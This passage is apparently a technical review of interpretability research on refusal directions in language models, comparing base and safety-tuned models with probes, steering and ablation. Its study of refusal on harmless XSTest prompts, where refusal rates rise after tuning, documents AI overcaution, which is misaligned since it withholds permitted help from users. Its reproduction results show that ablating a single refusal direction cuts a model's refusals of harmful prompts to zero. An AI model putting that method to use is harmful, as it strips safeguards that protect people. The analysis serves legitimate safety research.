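By the formula for ΔR, directions this far apart can have the same effect because only the component of v along g matters. Suppose R rises by 1 for each unit of the first coordinate and does not depend on the others. The directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) are 69 degrees apart, yet both raise R by 0.6 per unit. In a 2,048-dimensional stream, a random direction would typically change R by only about 0.02 per unit, so either direction would easily beat the random control. Beating that control shows that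 v has an unusually large component along g, as a great many vectors do.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove a more general version in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. If a vector has no first-order effect on any output token, adding it to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same first-order effect. A vector that meets this condition exactly may not exist, since a vocabulary contains far more tokens than the stream has dimensions. The condition is much easier to meet for a single behaviour, because R is one number and every vector at right angles to g satisfies it.

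Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, they steered traits such as formality and politeness, then added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. The results differed by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. In Llama, two sentiment vectors 123 degrees apart also gave similar scores. We would expect similar scores if the vectors were interchangeable, but also if none of them had much effect. The comparison needs evidence that each vector changed the behaviour relative to no steering.

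### The model has to refuse in the first place

Leung tried to reproduce the result of Arditi and colleagues on two small chat models, using a decision rule fixed in advance. Removing the refusal direction had to lower the refusal rate on harmful prompts by at least 0.5 from the baseline, and by at least 0.25 more than removing a random direction did. Adding the refusal direction had to raise the refusal rate on harmless prompts by the same margins.

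Gemma 3 1B refused only about 40 per cent of the harmful prompts to begin with, so even a fall to zero would have failed the rule. Leung recorded that the procedure could not test this model, not that the model had no refusal direction. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful prompt. Removing the fitted direction cut its refusal rate to zero, while removing the random direction left it at 100 per cent. On harmless prompts, adding the fitted direction raised refusals from 16 to 84 per cent, while adding the random direction gave 9 per cent. A second run with resampled prompts and a refitted direction gave similar results. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/32 after rounding, which suggests about 32 prompts per condition, but that is enough to detect effects this large.

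The random control is more convincing for addition than for removal here, since removing a random direction would hardly alter the activations. Leung claims only that intervening on one direction is enough to control refusal in this model.

Adding a direction to cause refusals requires prompts that the model normally answers, and a model can also refuse too often to leave enough of them. Llama 3.2 3B declined nearly all the recent-event questions it couldn't answer, so *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* had only 12 wrong answers to try to turn into refusals. Removing a direction requires a model that refuses reliably, which makes that test hard to apply to base models.

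### What a null result can show

An intervention may have no effect even though the model uses the information. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two coordinates is high, and both are high for harmful requests. Removing one coordinate doesn't stop the refusals, although adding either to a harmless request would cause a refusal. The intervention may also be in the wrong place, as when Zhao and colleagues applied the refusal direction only to the request. It may be too weak, or the scorer may miss a change in how the model refuses. The sample may also be too small to show an effect. If none of 30 responses changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as 10 per cent.

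A null result is more informative if a different intervention changes the behaviour of the same model. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) provides an example from models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many task variables from the internal states, but removing the probes' directions had about as little effect as removing random ones. Intervening on the full states had much larger effects, so the null result is evidence that the models did not rely on the probes' directions in particular. The models could still have used the task variables through other directions.

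## Base models: what remains without safety training

Several studies have compared the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts in a base model with the same direction in its tuned version. Some report that base models already refuse and have a refusal direction, while others report that safety training builds the direction almost from scratch. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from taking activations at different tokens and from treating harmfulness labels as refusal labels.

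### Where to probe, and whose reply to predict

A base model has no token that marks the start of a reply, so each study has to choose where to read activations. Llorente-Saguer uses the maximum over the tokens of the plain prompt in both base and tuned models. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) adds a line break after the request and takes the base model's activation there, but uses the last template token in the tuned model. Reblitz-Richardson uses the same template token in both.

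Each choice has a drawback. The maximum over tokens describes the request rather than the start of a reply. Using different tokens in the two models mixes the effects of training and token choice. A shared template avoids that, but the base model may have seen few examples of it. In an informal study posted on an online forum in 2024, the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked with its chat template, while base Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until the researchers changed the template slightly.

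A base model predicts text by many kinds of writers, so whether it refuses a harmful request also depends on the surrounding text. A refusal is a likely continuation if the request appears in a transcript between a user and a polite assistant, but much less likely if it appears in a crime novel. It makes sense to ask whether a tuned model refuses a given request because the model nearly always writes as the same assistant, whereas for a base model the question has no answer until the surrounding text is specified.

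Most studies avoid the problem by using harmful and harmless labels instead. In a base model, this contrast may capture only h, the shift due to harmful content in the two-by-two design. The resulting direction would still separate harmful from harmless prompts very well, even if nothing in the model corresponded to f, the shift due to refusing.

A weak probe score is just as inconclusive. The model may represent a coming refusal at a token other than the one probed, or only when the prompt makes clear that an assistant is about to reply. There may also be too few prompts to find the direction.

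### How often base models refuse

The forum study gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted the responses that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the harmful requests and 3 per cent of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 3 per cent of the harmless ones. LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests. In a later check, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13 per cent. Only the Qwen model is small by this report's standard. Many of its refusals read much like a chat model's.

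The gap between 48 and 3 per cent means that the responses depend on some difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. But searching for phrases also counts statements of not understanding the request, or not knowing how to help, as refusals. Pythia's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 13 to 100 per cent when the prompt opened with a description of a helpful and polite assistant, and many of those refusals were of this kind. The model itself was unchanged, so a base model's refusal rate depends as much on the prompt as on the model.

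Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested three larger base models on 250 harmless XSTest prompts. They searched the responses for stock phrases and found that Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4 per cent of the prompts, Llama-3.1-8B 6.0 per cent and Qwen3-8B 17.2 per cent. Qwen's 95 per cent interval is 12.8 to 22.0 per cent, so sampling error can't explain its higher rate. After supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of everyday and safety data, the three rates rose to 36.0, 59.6 and 62.4 per cent.

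Nguyen and colleagues also report that, on one benchmark, the Gemma base model gave harmful answers to 72.1 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 65.5 per cent for Llama and 33.3 per cent for Qwen. The remaining responses can't all be counted as refusals, because base models often give rambling or irrelevant responses, which aren't harmful either.

Instruction tuning doesn't guarantee that a model will produce refusals to label. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 per cent of the requests in a harmful benchmark. Its refusal rate was lower than the average for the three base models in the forum study, though the prompts and scoring differed. Reblitz-Richardson found that the tuned OLMo-3 refused only about 17 per cent of requests in which the user's intent was graded most severe.

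A base model's own refusals are better labels than the harmfulness of the requests. If a model refuses 48 of 100 harmful requests, a researcher can train a probe to distinguish those 48 from the other 52. By the formula given earlier, the standard deviation of AUROC under chance would be about 0.06, small enough to detect a fairly strong signal. The researcher would first need to sort the 52 into real answers and nonsense. Sampling several continuations of each prompt would also help, since a request refused in nine samples out of ten differs from one refused in five. None of the base-model comparisons below uses such labels.

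### Refusals in the pretraining text

Base models may refuse because their training data includes conversations in which chatbots refused. The developers of Qwen2 say that its pretraining data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Galichin and colleagues found a possible trace of such data in Qwen2.5. They trained sparse autoencoders on several base models and applied them to the tuned versions. The autoencoders usually reconstructed the tuned models' activations somewhat less well than the base models', but for Qwen2.5 the difference was minimal, which the researchers attribute to conversation data in Qwen's pretraining.

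Filtering can have a similar effect without adding any refusals. Gemma 2's developers removed unsafe text from its pretraining data. If that removed examples of people complying with harmful requests, refusals would make up a larger share of the remaining responses.

LLaMA 1 is the most useful case for separating these explanations because its web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can refuse without training on chatbot transcripts. People also turn down requests in ordinary text, often because they don't know how to help. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version were long and moralising. Chatbot text may therefore explain why newer base models refuse in a chatbot's style, although the models differ in many other ways.

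A base model that learned to predict refusals from transcripts in its training data may well represent them, so this contamination doesn't make a probe's score wrong. But it undermines the assumption that a base model shows what a model is like before it has learned anything about assistants refusing. Models with public training data are better suited to that comparison, since researchers can search the data for refusals.

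### Harm is readable in small base models

There is strong evidence that small base models distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer tested the base versions of the four small models in the earlier survey, using the same prompts and the maximum over tokens. The first two columns of scores below are for the base models. The last two are for the tuned models, one using a direction fitted on the tuned model and the other using a direction fitted on the base model, in that order. Pairs of numbers are AUROC and the true-positive rate at 1 per cent false positives.

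| Model | Base model, own direction | Base model, random direction (AUROC) | Angle between base and tuned directions | Tuned model, own direction | Tuned model, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.987, 0.836 | 0.589 | 18° | 0.975, 0.643 | 0.973, 0.597 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.987, 0.840 | 0.675 | 17° | 0.987, 0.821 | 0.988, 0.815 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.980, 0.819 | 0.702 | 39° | 0.988, 0.827 | 0.978, 0.754 |
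| Gemma-3-1B | 0.970, 0.713 | 0.569 | 73° | 0.979, 0.751 | 0.922, 0.175 |

(The base models' own directions come from the optimiser and the other fitted directions from the plain difference in means, so the second column isn't directly comparable with the last two.)

With the same optimiser, probes on the base models score within 0.011 AUROC of probes on the tuned models, and in Qwen3.5 the base model scores slightly higher. If the probes measured refusal, safety training should make a larger difference, so they probably measure harmful content or wording that goes with it. Even without a trained probe, one random direction in the base Llama model reached 0.70, with the sign chosen afterwards. There was only one random draw per model, so the random-direction column gives only a rough idea of the score to expect by chance, not a null distribution.

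In three families, the base model's direction works almost as well in the tuned model as the tuned model's own direction. The small angles between the two directions are less informative than they look, because both directions come from the same 100 prompts per class and share the chance differences between those prompts, and because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights. A direction computed from shuffled labels, with the same shuffle in both models, would probably also turn by a modest angle. Without that control, an angle of 17 degrees mostly shows that tuning changed the activation space little. The base direction still separates new prompts, which is better evidence that a harm signal in particular survived.

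In Gemma-3, by contrast, the direction turned by 73 degrees between the base and tuned models. The base direction's detection rate in the tuned model fell to 17.5 per cent, although its AUROC was still 0.92. If all axes had equal variance, a direction with a cosine of 0.29 to the tuned model's own would keep only 29 per cent of its d-prime and reach an AUROC of about 0.72. The base direction's AUROC was much higher, so most of the turn must have been towards axes that have little effect on separation. Its detection rate at the strict threshold, however, was lower than the 37 per cent or so that the equal-variance formula predicts for an AUROC of 0.92. Perhaps a few harmless prompts score unusually high along the base direction.

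Gemma still has the harm signal after tuning, since a direction fitted on the tuned model reaches 0.979. Transfer is not equally good both ways, and the tuned direction gave 0.889 when applied to the base model. Llorente-Saguer leaves the cause open and lists noise in the fitted directions as one possible explanation. In Qwen3.5, by contrast, the angles between the variants' directions stayed between 11 and 27 degrees at every size from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters.

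### A reliable base direction that barely resembles the later one

The strongest evidence that safety training builds something new comes from Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from before and after tuning. The base model's direction was computed from 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, and estimates from random halves of those prompts agreed almost perfectly (0.99 after correction). Its cosine with the tuned model's refusal direction was only 0.155 (95 per cent interval 0.147 to 0.162), an angle of about 81 degrees. Estimation error can't explain the low cosine, because correcting for the imperfect reliability of both directions raises it only to about 0.156.

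The base model's direction didn't move towards the tuned model's refusal direction during the last stage of pretraining. Over 13 checkpoints from that stage, its cosine with its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, while its cosine with the tuned model's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

A cosine of 0.155 is still above the covariance-matched chance threshold of 0.070 mentioned earlier. But the study uses a matched threshold of 0.41 for another comparison at the same token, between refusal and moral judgement, and 0.155 would fall below that.

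The two thresholds probably differ because they answer different questions. If v is a fixed direction of length one and we draw random directions with covariance Σ, the average squared cosine is roughly

vᵀΣv / tr(Σ)

which is the share of the total variance that lies along v. The tuned refusal direction has very little variance, less than at least 90 per cent of matched random directions, so matched draws rarely come near it. Two matched draws resemble each other much more, because both lean towards the high-variance axes. To ask whether the base direction is closer to this particular refusal direction than a random one would be, fixing the refusal direction is reasonable. The random draws should then follow the base model's covariance at that token, and the study did not measure the participation ratio there.

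Even if the overlap is real, it is small. The squared cosine is 0.024, so the later direction accounts for 2.4 per cent of the base direction's squared length. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the base model has a weak precursor and that post-training builds most of the refusal direction.

That conclusion goes a bit further than the measurement. The study uses a subspace for moral content, which had a cosine of 0.757 between the base and fine-tuned models, as evidence that its method can detect continuity. But it measured moral content on ordinary text and refusal at the template token before the reply. Tuning gives that token a new function, so any direction there might change a lot. The study lacks a control contrast at the same token that is unrelated to refusal, such as French versus English requests. If the cosine for that contrast also fell to about 0.15, the drop would reflect a general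 change at the token rather than a change specific to refusal.

The contrast in the base model also compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, rather than refused prompts with answered ones. If the base direction is mostly h and the tuned one is mostly f, we'd expect a low cosine between them, and it wouldn't rule out a separate representation of refusing in the base model. The direction's variance loosely fits this reading. It was near the bottom of the range in the tuned model but at the 37th percentile in the base model, which might happen if the base contrast picks up ordinary differences in content.

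Du and Hu computed the cosine between the direction for unanswerable questions and the safety-refusal direction in six pairs of base and tuned models. Tuning changed it by 0.037 on average and by at most 0.110. They infer that the separation between the two directions mostly predates instruction tuning. This is compatible with the OLMo result, because both directions can turn while staying nearly perpendicular to each other. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a low cosine before and after training is weak evidence that either direction stayed where it was.

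### Different training gives different refusal directions

Comparing a direction in a base model with "the" refusal direction after safety training assumes that there is only one such refusal direction. Nguyen and colleagues tested this assumption by training copies of three base models in three ways. One copy of each model learned to imitate example responses, a second learned to imitate responses that first reasoned about whether the request was safe, and a third learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The researchers then computed difference-in-means directions from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

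In all three model families, each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. The directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from training on reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the size of the mean difference relative to the activations' norm peaked around layers 22 to 30 after imitation or preference training, but rose gradually across layers after training on reasoning.

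The training data differed slightly because the preference method needed paired responses and used a different set of prompts, which weakens the claim that the training method alone caused the differences between the directions. Still, if three ways of teaching refusal to one base model give three directions, a low cosine with one of them doesn't show that the base model has no precursor for the others. The cosine of 0.155 in OLMo-3 therefore applies only to the direction that OLMo-3's particular training produced.

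Nguyen and colleagues also changed activations layer by layer in the tuned models and found that even changes at the first layer usually affected refusal. They take this as a sign that the models had already learned concepts of harm in pretraining. The result does not necessarily support that conclusion, because changing the first layer is close to changing the words of the prompt, which will affect any model that responds differently to harmful prompts.

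### Old features with a new role

A middle position is that tuning builds the refusal direction out of parts the base model already had. Galichin and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B, using a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features trained on the base model. They measured how much more strongly each feature responded to harmful than to harmless prompts at layer 15 in both the base and tuned models. They then took the top 64 features from each model and looked for the weighted sum, with no negative weights, that came closest to the tuned model's refusal direction.

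The features that responded most in the tuned model gave a cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.34 for those that responded most in the base model. Only 5 of the 64 features were in both groups. All the features came from the base model's dictionary, so the tuned model seems to respond to harmful prompts with existing features that were mostly inactive on such prompts before tuning. *Feature Drift* takes its title from this change.

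Both cosines are above chance by the simplest standard. The best sum of 64 unrelated directions in a stream of 2,304 dimensions, with no negative weights allowed, would typically have a cosine of about √(32/2304), or 0.12. The formula uses 32 because about half of the 64 weights would otherwise be negative and are set to zero. An overlap of 5 features is also far above chance, since two random lists of 64 features from 65,536 would nearly always share none. The base model's features for harmful prompts are therefore related to the later refusal direction, as in OLMo-3. A fairer baseline would use features that respond about equally to both kinds of prompt.

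The results only partly support the idea that the tuned model reuses the base model's features. A cosine of 0.51 accounts for about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The other three quarters may involve base features outside the top 64, or something the dictionary lacks. Some of the difference between the two lists may also come from token position, because the study used a line break in the base model and a template token in the tuned one. Running the tuned model on the line-break format would separate the effect of position from the effect of tuning.

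The causal test is more informative. In the tuned model, the direction built from that model's 64 features reproduced most of the real refusal direction's effect, although the cosine between the two was only 0.51. Removing it had about the same effect as removing the real direction, and adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts. Removing the direction built from the base model's features had much less effect, and adding it caused refusals in under 5 per cent of cases.

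### Why directions can transfer one way and not the other

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found the same asymmetry in whole directions. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the small Qwen-1.5-0.5B, using harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. A refusal direction from a tuned model worked in the base model, but one from a base model had limited effect in the tuned model. Truth directions, by contrast, were very similar before and after tuning, and interventions with them transferred well.

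Cosine similarity can't measure this asymmetry because it is the same in either order. The formula ΔR ≈ α(g·v) from the causal tests shows how the asymmetry can arise. Suppose the base direction is (1, 0) and the tuned direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the refusal score depends only on the first coordinate in the base model, so g is (1, 0), and only on the second in the tuned model, so g is (0, 1).

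| Direction added | Effect per unit in the base model | Effect per unit in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Base direction (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Tuned direction (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The direction taken from the tuned model works in both models, while the one taken from the base model works only in the base model. The tuned model's direction still contains the information about harm that the base model's continuation depends on, but the tuned model itself now depends on something else.

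This helps reconcile the forum study with the OLMo result. In the forum study, adding a refusal direction to the base models raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 per cent, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, removing either direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. The study concludes that chat training reinforces a mechanism that these models already had. In LLaMA 1 7B, removing the direction didn't significantly change the base model's refusals, and the base direction didn't work in the chat version.

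The experiments on Qwen and Gemma show that the base models respond to the tuned direction, but not that the tuned models still rely on the base direction. Du and colleagues, who also tested both models, found limited transfer from base to tuned. The forum study also reports no random-direction control. It gives good evidence that base models can refuse, but weaker evidence that they do so by the same mechanism as chat models.

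### How far the findings agree

Most of these findings fit one account. In pretraining, a model learns to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a probe can read this distinction from the words of the request. The model also learns to continue a conversation with a refusal, at a rate that depends heavily on the framing. Tuning leaves the distinction largely intact in three of the four small families. It also changes what happens at the start of the reply, partly by using features the base model already had.

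On this account, the angles of 17 to 39 degrees in the small models and 81 degrees in OLMo-3 don't conflict. The small angles were measured on the tokens of the request and the large one on the token before the reply, and Zhao and colleagues found that chat models encode harmfulness and refusal respectively at these positions. The account is still a conjecture, because the studies used different models, sizes and prompts. Gemma-3, where the direction turned by 73 degrees on the request's tokens, doesn't fit it neatly. Measuring both positions in the same pairs of base and tuned models would test the account directly, and doing so in the four small families would need little compute.

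The remaining disagreement is over whether tuning strengthens an existing refusal mechanism or builds a new one. The answer may differ between models. Tuning is more likely to strengthen an existing mechanism in Qwen, whose pretraining included conversation data, than in a model pretrained on little such data.

### Four scores and what each supports

This example uses invented numbers to show how the same kind of score can mean different things. Suppose a researcher reruns the whole pipeline, including the choice of layer, with shuffled labels and gets an average AUROC of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.04. For brevity, the example uses these values as the noise floor for every row, although a real study would need a separate floor for each set of prompts.

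| Invented case | Probe AUROC | Text-only AUROC | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, early layer, benchmark prompts | 0.60 | 0.99 | Nothing beyond noise |
| Base model, middle layer, benchmark prompts | 0.97 | 0.99 | A real separation, concept unidentified |
| Base model, same middle layer, matched prompts | 0.74 | 0.60 | Evidence of harm content |
| Tuned model, refused against answered harmful prompts | 0.85 | 0.62 | A candidate refusal signal |

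The score of 0.60 is half a standard deviation above the floor, and about three in ten label shuffles would score as high. A classifier that sees only the words separates the prompts almost perfectly, so the low score doesn't mean the prompts are hard to tell apart. At an early layer, attention may not yet have brought information from those words to the token the researcher chose.

The probe's score of 0.97 is too far above the floor to be due to chance, but a classifier using only the words in the prompts scores slightly higher. The probe could be detecting harm, a few alarming words or the style of the benchmark, so we can't tell from its score whether the model represents refusal.

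On matched prompts, the score at the same layer drops to 0.74, but this result is more informative because word counts alone now reach only 0.60. The 0.14 difference suggests that the base model has computed something about harm that word counts miss. It isn't evidence of refusal, because the labels don't depend on any response.

Only the last comparison uses the model's behaviour, separating the harmful requests it refused from those it answered. Since all the prompts are harmful, the mere presence of harm can't distinguish the two groups, and the probe scores 0.23 higher than the text baseline. The refused requests might still be more severe or more explicit, so the signal is only a candidate until an intervention supports it. The same comparison in a base model would be better evidence about refusal there than any score for separating harmful from harmless prompts.

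Margin correlations would make this table harder to interpret. If the researcher builds a subspace that contains the mean difference and uses the nearest-centroid margin, the correlation is 1 in every row, including the one that is pure noise. If the subspace margin is instead the sum of five equal axes, of which only the first separates the classes, the pooled formula from earlier gives these values:

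| Invented case | Probe AUROC | Pooled correlation | Within-class correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, early layer | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Base model, middle layer | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Base model, matched prompts | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Tuned model, refused against answered | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

As expected, the pooled correlation rises and falls with the AUROC. A researcher who took a high correlation as evidence of a single, well-formed refusal direction would choose the base model's middle layer on benchmark prompts, where the text baseline outperforms the probe. The same researcher would take the drop in correlation from 0.64 on benchmark prompts to 0.48 on matched prompts as evidence that refusal had become more spread out, although the layer, the model and the number of informative axes did not change.
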